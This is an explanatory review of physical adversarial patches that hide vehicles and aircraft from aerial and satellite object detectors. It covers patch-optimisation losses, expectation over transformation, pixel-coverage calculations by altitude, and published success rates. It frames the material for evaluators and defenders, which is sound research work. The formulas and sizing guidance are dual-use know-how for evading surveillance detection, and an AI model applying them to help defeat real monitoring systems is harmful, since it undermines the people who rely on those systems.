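# Adversarial patches against drone and satellite imagery: how viewing angle, distance and scale change physical attacks

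## Adversarial patches and images taken from above

An adversarial patch is a pattern of limited size, typically a printed square or strip, that an attacker computes to make an image-recognition model fail and places in a scene. The attacker does not alter the camera or the software. A neural network turns pixel values into scores by fixed arithmetic, so someone with a copy of the network can calculate which colours, in which places, will raise or lower a chosen score. Most of the research concerns cameras near the ground, such as those in cars and security systems. A smaller body of work, which began in 2018, concerns cameras on drones, aircraft and satellites. These collect more imagery than people can look through, so software often examines it first, and a human analyst may never see an object that the software misses.

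*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the universal patch, a single pattern meant to work on many objects, scenes and viewpoints. Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. An image classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. They reasoned that because a classifier must give the whole picture one label, training rewards it for responding to the most salient item, and the patch was more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a toaster patch to have little effect on a model that labels every object separately. A patch meant to hide a car or a person from such a model has to be computed differently.

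### Boxes, scores and pixels

A detector is a model that draws a box around each object and names it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked a detector called YOLOv2, whose design shows where a patch acts. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, so a picture 416 pixels square becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell has five candidate boxes, which makes 845 for the whole picture, nearly all of them empty. For each box, the network outputs a position, a width and height, an objectness score (its confidence that the box contains any object at all) and a class score for every category it was trained on. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, and where several of the remaining boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the highest-scoring one.

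To hide an object from a detector, a patch must lower the score of every candidate box on the object below the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a patch that lowers a box's score from 0.95 to 0.45 leaves the object detected. YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO common in aerial work, outputs three grids at different scales and detects small objects better than earlier versions. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region.

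Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so they mark a vehicle as a filled shape. If a patch changes only the labels of the pixels it covers, the rest of the vehicle is still labeled as a vehicle. To succeed, the patch must also change the labels on parts of the vehicle it does not cover.

### How an attacker computes the pattern

Training a model means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Computing a patch uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the patch. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, set the loop out in full for aircraft seen from above. It starts with a patch of random colours. Software pastes the patch into a training image through a mask $M$, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere:

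$$x^* = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot P$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $P$ is the patch and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker runs the detector on $x^*$ and computes the loss from the detector's scores. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows which way to change each patch pixel to lower the loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process over many images.

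Most of the aerial work uses the loss from Thys and colleagues or a close relative. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, carried it over to cars seen from above in this form:

$$L(P) = \max_k s_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The $s_k$ are the objectness scores of all the candidate boxes in the patched image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Lowering the first term is the attack itself. The other two keep the pattern printable:

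$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p - c\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2}$$

The non-printability score (NPS) adds up the distance from each patch pixel $p$ to the nearest colour in $C$, a set of colours that a printer can reproduce. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, where $h_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the next pixel across, and $v_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the next pixel down. TV is small for smooth patterns and large for speckle, which a camera would blur away.

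Because the first term takes a maximum, only the highest-scoring box in an image influences the update. This matters more in aerial images than in ground-level ones. In a picture of fifty parked cars, each step uses only the most confident detection. Lian and colleagues replaced the maximum with a term that draws on all the detected objects, and report a stronger patch and faster optimisation.

Thys and colleagues found that patches trained to lower the objectness score hid pedestrians better than patches trained to lower the class score. They tested the patches digitally, using software to add them to images, and counted the people the detector found without a patch as 100%. With a patch of random noise, the detector still found 87.14% of them. It found 77.58% with a patch trained to lower the "person" score, 39.31% with one trained to lower the product of the two scores, and 26.46% with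 one trained to lower objectness alone. Lowering the class score tended to change the label without removing the box, and one of the patches trained on the product came to resemble a teddy bear.

For segmentation the loss runs over pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used

$$L_{\mathrm{seg}} = \frac{\sum_u \max(p(u) - \tau,\,0)\;m(u)}{\sum_u m(u)}$$

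where $p(u)$ is the model's probability that pixel $u$ belongs to a vehicle and $m(u)$ is 1 on the true vehicle and 0 elsewhere. Pixels already below the threshold $\tau$ drop out, so the optimiser spends no effort on them.

### Averaging over sizes, rotations and lighting

A patch optimised for one exact picture usually stops working when the camera moves. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of the loss on one image, the attacker minimises its average over a chosen range of changes:

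$$P^* = \arg\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[L(x, t(P))\big]$$

$X$ is the set of training images, and $T$ is a distribution of random transformations that vary size, rotation, brightness, contrast and camera noise. The program approximates the average by drawing new transformations at each of thousands of steps and following the gradient through them. Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100.

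The method prepares a patch only for the variation that the attacker includes. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. A patch can already use any colour, so a wider range presumably means that it must be larger or will be less effective. Rotation illustrates this trade-off. Thys and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, which is enough for a person holding up a board. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) rotated patches for aircraft in overhead images through all 360 degrees, and the patches ended up as mostly circular patterns.

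### White-box access and transfer

An attacker needs access to a model to compute its gradients. A white-box attack is optimised with full access to the model it is later tested on, and most published results are of this type. Du and colleagues defend assuming full access because a target system may run a known open-source detector, and because the white-box case gives the defender an upper limit on the damage. An attacker without access to the target model must rely on transfer, the effect of a patch on a model it was not optimised against.

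Evidence is mixed on whether patches transfer between detectors. Thys and colleagues found that their YOLOv2 patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. In digital tests on aircraft with a range of newer detectors, Lian and colleagues report that average precision (a summary of detection accuracy) fell by up to 87.86% in white-box tests and up to 85.48% on models not used to optimise the patches. An evaluator who does not know which model a system runs should treat a white-box success rate as an upper limit for the attacks tried, and look for results on several unrelated architectures.

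### What changes when the camera looks down

Three public image collections supply much of the training and test data. Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016) presented COWC, or Cars Overhead with Context, in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*. It holds 32,716 cars from six regions at 15 cm per pixel, and researchers still train on it, as in *Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 on Travel Demand in Houston Area* (2026). Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017) introduced DOTA in *DOTA* with 2,806 images. The version in *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) has 11,268 satellite and airborne images, with 1.79 million objects in 18 categories. The version of VisDrone described in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (2020) has 263 video clips and 10,209 still images that DJI drones took over 14 Chinese cities. The drones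 flew 30 to 100 m up, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025).

Xia and colleagues point out that gravity keeps people and road signs upright in ordinary photographs, while a parked car seen from above may point in any direction. Ding and colleagues found all orientations about equally common in the DOTA dataset. A patch on a vehicle's roof turns with the vehicle, so it has to work at every rotation. By contrast, Brown and colleagues advised readers to keep their toaster sticker within 20 degrees of vertical.

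Targets are also small. In DOTA, 77% of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, against 43% in MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A car in COWC spans 24 to 48 pixels, and a patch on its roof covers only a fraction of those. An object's size in pixels depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground in metres that one pixel covers. Across DOTA this ranges from 0.1 m to 4.5 m, so a car 4.5 m long spans 45 pixels in the finest images and one pixel in the coarsest. In DOTA's images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-2, at 0.81 m, it spans five or six.

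Aerial images can contain many targets, with an average of 159 per image in DOTA against 7 in MS COCO. DOTA's images are much larger, though, and per million pixels it has about 14 objects, compared with about 27 in MS COCO. But the objects bunch together in car parks and harbours, and *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021) gives an average of 54 per training image for VisDrone, whose images are of ordinary size. Large images also do not fit in a graphics card's memory, so Ding and colleagues cut them into 1,024-pixel tiles that overlap by 200 pixels. An object in the overlap goes through the detector twice, and a patch has to suppress it both times.

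The camera's height also varies, from tens of metres to orbit. A drone can look straight down or far off to the side. The nadir angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down, so it is 0 degrees when the camera is directly overhead. A satellite's distance to the ground barely varies from one object to the next, but the light, haze and vegetation are different when it returns days later.

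### The first attack on satellite images

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues made these conditions part of the attack in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018). Xu and Ghamisi, in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), credit them as the first to show adversarial examples in satellite image classification. The target was a classifier that assigns one of 63 land-use labels, such as "hospital" or "crop field", to a whole picture. The test was digital and used 66 sequences of satellite images, each with at least eight views of the same place on different dates. It kept to easy conditions, with views less than 30 degrees off nadir, little cloud and a high sun.

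Czaja and colleagues drew an opaque square patch in the centre of each scene, made of flat cells half a metre wide, and used the ground sample distance recorded with each image to set its size. They optimised one pattern over images from several real satellite passes, instead of the simulated variations normally used in expectation over transformation. A patch 50 m wide produced the intended label in 19.2% of cases when optimised on one image and 53.1% when optimised on four. For a patch 30 m wide, the figures were 11.9% and 31.3%. Success rose with the number of pixels the patch covered.

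These patches are the size of a building plot, while the decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed for a vehicle roof is 2 m across. The 50 m patch made from four images caused some kind of error 67.3% of the time, but Czaja and colleagues reported no trial with an unoptimised square, so some of those errors may come simply from covering the middle of the picture.

### Counting successes

Papers on adversarial patches use different measures, so their percentages often cannot be compared directly. Detection research uses intersection over union to decide whether a detection matches a real object. This is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Average precision summarises recall and precision over all confidence thresholds, so even a large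 drop in it may not show how detection changes at the one threshold that a working system uses.

Attack success rate is the share of objects detected in the clean image that the model misses once the patch is present. Shrestha and colleagues count an object only if the model located it in the clean image with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, and they leave the rate undefined if there are no such objects. They also test a control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same place, and subtract its rate to get the net attack success. In one of their runs on computer-rendered aerial scenes, the detector RetinaNet missed 5.1% of vehicles with the patch and 3.4% with the control, a net of 1.7 points, even though the attack had white-box access to it. The segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101, which was not used in the optimisation, missed 76.8% with the patch and 17.3% with the control.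 Tests with printed patches sometimes use the objectness score ratio instead, which is mean objectness with the patch divided by mean objectness without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, though individual objects can still score above the detection threshold when the average is low.

### The evaluator's question

Someone judging a particular aerial system needs to know whether a patch, printed and laid where it can actually go, would make the model miss an object it otherwise finds at the heights and angles the system flies. They also need to know whether the patch would do this more often than a plain sheet of the same size.

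An evaluator first checks the geometry, because no later test matters if the patch covers only three pixels. The patch must cover enough pixels across the range of sizes at which the object appears and the nadir angles from which the camera views it. The evaluator then considers whether the patch sits on the object or beside it, and how printing, light and weather change its colours. After that, a control patch of the same size separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof, and the evaluator can interpret the results of physical trials. Drones that change course in response to what they detect need separate treatment, because they get further views of the same target. The last step is to consider defences, since a patch that fools an undefended model may still fail against a hardened one or against software that searches the image for patches.

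## Working out how many pixels the pattern gets

A patch affects a model only through the pixels it covers in the image. The number of pixels depends on the size of the patch, the camera and the camera's height, so an evaluator can calculate it before anyone prints the patch.

Light travels from the ground through the lens to the sensor in straight lines, which form two similar triangles. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ from the camera therefore spans

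$$L_{\mathrm{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels. Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, meaning the focal length in millimetres divided by the width of one sensor pixel in millimetres. When the camera points straight down, $d$ is the altitude $h$. Setting $L_{\mathrm{px}} = 1$ then gives the ground sample distance $g$:

$$g = \frac{h}{f}$$

Engineers often calculate the width of ground covered by one pixel as pixel pitch (the width of one sensor pixel) times altitude divided by focal length. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) applies this formula to drones looking for disease on vines. From 30 m, a 5 mm lesion covers 0.94 of a pixel. The paper concludes that drones can't detect millimetre-sized lesions from any practical flying height, though all its experiments used close-up photographs taken on the ground. The same calculation can show that an adversarial patch is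 too small to work from a given altitude.

### A two-metre patch at different heights

Shrestha and colleagues tested their 2 m roof decal with a virtual camera closely modelled on the one in the DJI Phantom 4, a consumer drone. The camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 84 degrees, so half the image (640 pixels) covers 42 degrees, and the focal length in pixels is $f = 640/\tan 42° = 710.79$. At 40 m, the ground sample distance is 40/710.79, or 0.056 m per pixel, and the decal spans 2/0.056, or about 36 pixels.

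The table extends the calculation to other heights and to three public image sets: COWC, the Gaofen-2 part of DOTA, and xView, a collection of satellite images. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a figure of 0.3 m per pixel for xView in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*.

| Image | Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Pixels in the whole patch | Patch width needed for 24 pixels |
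| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone at 20 m | 0.028 m | 71 | 5,050 | 0.7 m |
| Drone at 40 m | 0.056 m | 36 | 1,260 | 1.4 m |
| Drone at 60 m | 0.084 m | 24 | 560 | 2 m |
| COWC, from aircraft | 0.15 m | 13 | 180 | 3.6 m |
| xView, from satellite | 0.3 m | 7 | 44 | 7 m |
| Gaofen-2, from satellite | 0.81 m | 2.5 | 6 | 19 m |

Doubling the height halves the number of pixels across the patch and quarters the total number. At 0.3 m per pixel, a patch must be about 7 m wide to span the same 24 pixels across as a 2 m patch seen from a drone at 60 m. A 7 m square does not fit on the roof of a car or truck, so it would have to lie on the ground or on something much larger.

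These counts are for a sharp image taken from directly overhead. Blur from the lens, movement or file compression lowers the useful number, and an oblique view lowers it further by lengthening the distance and foreshortening the patch. The count that affects the model is also measured after any resizing. If software shrinks a 1,280-pixel frame to 416 pixels, the YOLOv2 input size in the earlier example, a patch 36 pixels wide becomes 12 pixels wide. Cutting a large image into tiles at full resolution leaves the count unchanged.

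An evaluator who has images but no flight record can calculate the ground sample distance from an object of known size. If a car 4.5 m long spans 60 pixels, the ground sample distance is 4.5/60, or 0.075 m. Shrestha and colleagues used a similar method for photographs of printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. They had planned to recover the camera's position from a frame of printed markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they used the known length of each model instead. Models work for this kind of test because $L_{\mathrm{px}}$ depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $d$. A tenth-size car photographed from a tenth of the distance spans the same number of pixels as the real one. The surface finish, the air between the camera and the car, and the motion of an aircraft do not scale this way.

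### How much of the pattern's detail survives

The digital version of a patch has its own grid of cells, called texels. A patch with $R$ texels across a side of $s$ metres has texels $s/R$ metres wide. Dividing the width of one image pixel on the ground by the width of one texel gives the number of texels across each pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Shrestha and colleagues use this ratio as a band limit, meaning a limit on how fine the detail in a pattern can be and still reach the image. Once a pixel spans more than about two texels, it mostly averages them. Their decal has 256 texels across 2 m, and they designed it for 0.056 m per pixel, so

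$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2} = 7.17$$

Each image pixel then mixes about 51 texels (7.17 squared), so a fine checkerboard of black and white texels would come out as flat grey. To stop the optimiser from relying on such fine detail, the method blurs the pattern by an amount set by $\rho$ before pasting it into each training image.

The same decal has 3.6 texels per pixel at 20 m, 10.8 at 60 m and 38 at a satellite's 0.3 m per pixel. Printing it more sharply would not help, because the number of pixels across the patch, $s/g$, does not depend on $R$. Extra texels only raise the number averaged into each pixel. The camera at 40 m records the equivalent of about 1,260 colour samples from the decal's 65,536 texels, and a satellite at 0.3 m per pixel records about 44.

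Sampling theory puts a rough limit on the detail a pattern can show, because a repeating stripe needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark bands. At 0.056 m per pixel, the narrowest pair the image can resolve is 11 cm wide, and about 18 pairs fit across 2 m. At 0.3 m per pixel, the narrowest pair is 60 cm wide, and three fit.

### Measured success at different heights

The best evidence on how altitude affects a fixed patch comes from GeoPatchCity, a set of 12,562 aerial images that Shrestha and colleagues rendered with a game engine. They placed the camera around ten vehicles at nine heights from 20 to 60 m, twelve nadir angles from 0 to 70 degrees and eight compass directions, with a small random shift each time. Software sets the camera's position, so the altitude and angle of every image are known exactly. The scenes include morning, midday and evening light, but the weather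 is always clear and nothing moves, so there is no motion blur.

Seven of the vehicles supplied 855 near-overhead views for optimising the decal. The evaluation set has 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups, at altitudes of 19 to 63 m and across the full range of angles. Each view had to include at least 900 pixels of the vehicle. The median target seen from 60 m in the whole collection covers only 694 pixels, so the test leaves out many of the distant and slanting views that a working system would have to handle.

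The results by altitude are for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model attacked with white-box access. They cover only near-overhead views, to separate the effect of height from that of angle. The number of misses in the table is each published rate multiplied by its number of views.

| Altitude | Pixels across the 2 m decal | Views in which the model found the clean vehicle | Missed with the decal | Attack success rate |
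| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 | 68 | 47 | 0.691 |
| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 | 55 | 10 | 0.182 |
| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 | 60 | 4 | 0.067 |
| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 | 55 | 2 | 0.036 |

Most of the effect is gone by 40 m, though the decal still spans 36 pixels. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect on this model at any height, so covering the roof does not alone explain the results. Shrestha and colleagues report that earlier aerial work by Adhikari and colleagues also found that patches weakened with distance.

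The drop between the two lowest bands is too large to be explained by the small number of views. The difference between the two highest bands is four misses against two, which could easily be chance. The views are not independent, since they repeatedly show the same three vehicles. When Shrestha and colleagues combined all viewing angles, the results varied most between vehicles in the lowest band, where the attack was strongest.

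The band limit probably explains only part of the decline. Shrestha and colleagues regard the decline as consistent with it, since a higher camera averages away more of the pattern. But they fixed the blur for 0.056 m per pixel, which corresponds to a height of 40 m. Below that height the camera resolves finer detail than the pattern contains, so most of the design should reach the image, yet success fell from 69% to 18% between two height ranges that are both below 40 m. The decal also covers fewer pixels as the camera climbs, regardless of how much detail survives. The mix of vehicles in each height range may matter too, since the decal tended to improve the model's outline of the box truck.

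Because the blur was fixed, the table also covers only one design, tested at different heights. A pattern made for 60 m, with coarser shapes, might do better there than 3.6%. The figures do not carry over to other models. Against the detector RetinaNet, the decal did about as well as the unoptimised control at every height, so altitude had hardly any effect to weaken. An evaluator can conclude that 24 pixels across was too few for one decal against one model, but cannot infer a minimum for patches in general.

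### When the printed size does not match the planned size

A patch can also fail because it appears at a size the attacker did not plan for. Hartnett and colleagues optimised a patch 160 pixels wide on xView images, which at 0.3 m per pixel represents a square 48 m on a side. They then printed patches on sheets 4 ft (1.2 m) square, about a fortieth of that width, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 ft (122 m). If the drone's lens had about the same field of view as the virtual one described above, the sheet spanned roughly 11 pixels of the 1,920-pixel-wide video frame from that height.

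They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended, and they suspect scale was the main reason. In a software test on an xView image, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect entirely, and so did resizing the image around it. Randomly resizing one of the patches to between half and double size during optimisation did not improve the results. Other researchers have had more success with patterns built for a range of sizes, which the next section covers.

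*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues on what appears to be the same trial, puts the limit at about 100 ft (30 m). Above that height, the camera images no longer showed the patterns clearly. At 100 ft the patterns had some effect, with the models marking the Jeep as two separate objects. Under the same lens assumption, the sheet would have spanned about 43 pixels at that height.

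For surveillance from long distances, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields. The required size depends on how many pixels the pattern needs. At 0.3 m per pixel, 24 pixels cover 7 m of ground. The larger patches in the Jeep study were 320 pixels wide and would cover 96 m, close to the length of a football field. Zhang and colleagues recommend that defenders use a model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible scale, because this forces an attacker to build an enormous patch.

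### What "satellite" means in these studies

Many papers on aerial patches mention satellites in the title or opening lines, but the cameras in their physical trials were much closer to the ground. Du and colleagues present their work as a study of satellite images and conclude that printed patches are a real threat to networks that process such images. They took their photographs from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. Their roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 m. At 0.3 m per pixel, it would span about 4 pixels by 3, with 50 texels across each pixel, and the 20 cm strips laid around cars would be narrower than one pixel. The trial is good evidence about cameras at low altitude, but little reason to expect the same patches to work from orbit.

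*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also discusses aerial and satellite imagery, with cameras at about 40 and 60 m. Its printed patch sizes and range of physical scores match those of Du and colleagues, so an evaluator should not count the two papers as independent trials.

Other studies use satellite images but add the patches digitally. Czaja and colleagues did this in their attack on land-use labels. IQT, an American technology investment organisation, pasted ten existing patches into 1,667 pieces of satellite imagery, at random sizes and positions, to train a model that finds patches. Software can paste a patch at any size, so these tests do not show that anyone could build the patch at the size the image implies.

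*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) is probably the most serious attempt to design a pattern for a particular satellite sensor. The team overlaps with the one behind the car trial. Some satellites run a small network on board that labels each scene cloudy or clear, and they transmit only the clear ones. A pattern that makes the network label a clear scene cloudy would keep the whole image from reaching the ground. The team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and restricted the pattern to mixtures of them, so that someone could in principle paint it. But the images, from the European satellite Sentinel-2A, had a resolution of 20 m per pixel, so even the 4-by-5-pixel pattern they draw as an example would cover 80 by 100 m. They tested the attack only in software and list practical constraints that prevented a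 physical trial.

Satellites that use radar need a different calculation. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from microwave echoes, so an attacker would place metal corner reflectors instead of a printed pattern. Zhang and colleagues note that a reflector only a foot wide can return as strong an echo as a target of 500 m², so pixel counts based on physical width do not limit this kind of attack in the same way. However, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *SAIPAS* that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a radar recognition system, and that all the published tests are simulations.

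In 2022 Lian and colleagues wrote that researchers had done little work on physical attacks against satellite and aerial imagery. Several teams have since tested printed patches with ordinary cameras from drones and buildings. There appears to be no published trial in which a satellite photographed an adversarial patch on the ground, though unpublished military tests may exist.

Without a satellite, an evaluator can still partly test whether a patch would work from orbit. The virtual drone camera described above would reach 0.3 m per pixel at a height of 213 m, and shrinking images taken at 60 m by a factor of about 3.6 gives the same pixel count. Neither method reproduces the haze, optics or processing of a real satellite image. But if a patch fails at that pixel count in clean images, there is little reason to expect it to work from orbit.

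## Patterns built to work at several sizes

A target's size in pixels depends on its physical size as well as the camera's altitude. An image of an airfield, for example, can show light aircraft beside airliners. Researchers often treat both kinds of variation as a single multi-scale problem and handle them by resizing the pasted patch in software. But a change in altitude leaves the printed patch the same size, whereas scaling the patch to a larger or smaller aircraft means printing it at a different size.

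Resizing a pattern for targets of different sizes means printing it at a different size for each one. A change in altitude alone requires no resizing, because a printed sheet shrinks in the image along with the car it lies on. But the camera records less of the pattern's detail from higher up, and tests that resize the patch cleanly in software may understate that loss.

### Scaling the patch to each aircraft

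In an image at 0.3 m per pixel, a fighter 10 m across has a bounding box about 33 pixels wide, and an airliner 60 m across has one about 200 pixels wide. A patch 30 pixels square covers about 80% of the fighter's box but only about 2% of the airliner's. If the detector misses the fighter, that may be simply because little of it is still visible. A patch 8 pixels square suits the fighter but covers less than 0.2% of the airliner's box.

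Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, dealt with this mismatch by setting the patch's width and height from the width $w$ and height $h$ of each aircraft's box:

$$w_P = \frac{\alpha w}{4}, \qquad h_P = \frac{\alpha h}{4}$$

The attacker chooses the constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the patch is about 8 pixels wide on the fighter and 50 on the airliner, and it covers a sixteenth of each box.

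Their method, Patch-Noobj, starts from a small square of random colours, stretches a copy to fit each aircraft and runs the detector YOLOv3 on the result. It then computes the same confidence loss that trained YOLOv3, but with the aircraft deleted from the list of correct answers. Apart from a constant weight, each box on an aircraft now adds

$$-\log(1 - C)$$

to the loss, where $C$ is its objectness score. A box that scores 0.95 adds 3.0, and one that scores 0.05 adds only 0.05, so the optimiser pushes the scores towards zero. A total variation term keeps the pattern smooth. The loss sums over boxes, so every aircraft in the image influences each step. Ships, bridges and other objects stay on the list of correct answers, and the detector still found most of them: their average precision fell by 1.4 points on DOTA and 3.3 on NWPU VHR-10, another collection of overhead images.

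YOLOv3's average precision for aircraft fell from 93.1% to 44.9% on DOTA, from 88.1% to 64.2% on NWPU VHR-10 and from 92.0% to 71.8% on RSOD. Patches made for YOLOv3 also lowered the average precision of YOLOv5 by a mean of 23.8 points and that of Faster R-CNN by a mean of 19.0. These were all digital tests on detectors that are now several generations old.

The experiments don't show how much the scaling itself contributed. Lu and colleagues also tried the loss from Thys and colleagues, which reduced average precision on DOTA by 27.7 points instead of 48.2, but they used the same scaling with both losses. They didn't test a fixed-size patch or an unoptimised one on the aircraft.

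### The adaptive patch and its benchmark

The attack that Lian and colleagues call AP-PA, for adaptive-patch-based physical attack, uses a slightly different rule. It keeps the patch square and fixes the ratio $r_s$ of its area to the area of the target's box:

$$w_P = h_P = \sqrt{r_s\, w\, h}$$

On a box 40 pixels by 20, with a ratio of one sixteenth, the patch is about 7 pixels square. Lu's rule with $\alpha = 1$ would squash it to 10 by 5. Aircraft can point in any direction, and both rules wrongly change the size of the simulated patch as the aircraft turns, whereas a printed patch stays the same size. The change occurs because an upright box around a cross-shaped aircraft has up to twice the area when the fuselage is parallel to an edge of the image as when it is diagonal.

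The attack term is the mean objectness of the $n$ detections left after the software has discarded overlapping boxes:

$$L_{\mathrm{obj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(\mathrm{obj})$$

Lian and colleagues trained ten detectors on DOTA and optimised the patches on aircraft from RSOD. They counted each detector's result on clean images as 100% and included a patch of random noise to measure the effect of simply covering the aircraft. The table gives the digital results for patches on the aircraft, each tested on the detector it was made for.

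| Detector | Average precision with noise patch | With optimised patch | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 35.9 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 10.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 31.6 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 22.8 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 22.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 48.5 |
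| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 50.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 15.4 |

The headline drops of 87.86% and 85.48% both come from YOLOv2, the weakest model in the set. The second was caused by a patch made for YOLOv5x. That patch left YOLOv2 with 8.7% of its average precision, while YOLOv5x itself kept 73.9%. The benchmark is therefore best read as a comparison of detectors released between about 2015 and 2021, not as a prediction of how a current model would perform.

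AP-PA lowered white-box average precision by 2 to 4 points more than patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and the four larger YOLOv5 models, and by 14 points more on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model, its reduction was 7 points smaller. Lian and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss function, so this benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of scaling either.

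Their physical evidence is more limited. They photographed patches with a camera and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a DOTA image, which tests the colours, but software did the resizing. They also photographed patches on model aircraft from several angles and distances, but they show the results as example pictures and don't report a success rate for each distance.

*The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) reports that a scale-adaptive patch had a high success rate in hiding targets from three detectors. The experiments used MAR20, an image dataset whose targets vary widely in size.

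### Training for a range of altitudes

*Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022) addresses changing altitude with images that a DJI Mini 2 drone took from 25 to 120 m. During optimisation, the team resized the patch to match the height recorded with each image, so one pattern had to work at every height. The loss was an object loss plus a small multiple of a detection loss. At a detection threshold of 0.3, patches trained with both losses hid 88.5% of objects from one of the two detectors tested, compared with 85.2% for the object loss alone and 73.9% for the detection loss alone.

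Older methods worked best at opposite ends of the range. On the same detector, a patch made with the loss from Thys and colleagues hid 90% of objects at 25 to 40 m and 59% at 105 to 120 m, while Patch-Noobj hid 30% in the lowest band and 78% in the highest. The new pattern hid 85% to 91% across the whole range. A random patch hid only about 1%, so almost none of the effect comes from covering the target.

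The team pasted those patches in with software. They also photographed printed patches from the air, with thousands of patched objects for each detector. The table compares the two kinds of test, both of which targeted YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Pasted patches fooled one of these detectors far more easily than the other.

| Altitude | Pasted, easier detector | Pasted, harder detector | Photographed, YOLOv3 | Photographed, YOLOv5 |
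| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–40 m | 91% | 28% | 45% | 44% |
| 45–60 m | 89% | 30% | 73% | 50% |
| 65–80 m | 90% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| 85–100 m | 89% | 46% | 24% | 9% |
| 105–120 m | 85% | 64% | 12% | 0% |

(The published table of photographed results has a percentage sign over figures such as 0.24. But 0.24% of the 1,600 objects in that band would be 3.84 objects, so the figures must be proportions.)

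The digital tests did not reveal the drop in physical success above 85 m. At those heights, the success rate of digitally pasted patches barely changed on one detector and more than doubled on the other, while the rate for photographed patches fell sharply on both. Photographed patches also had a lower success rate against YOLOv3 in the lowest altitude band than in the next one up, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the closest view is best for the attacker. The detectors are dated, but much of the high-altitude loss probably comes from the camera and the print, which a newer detector wouldn't change.

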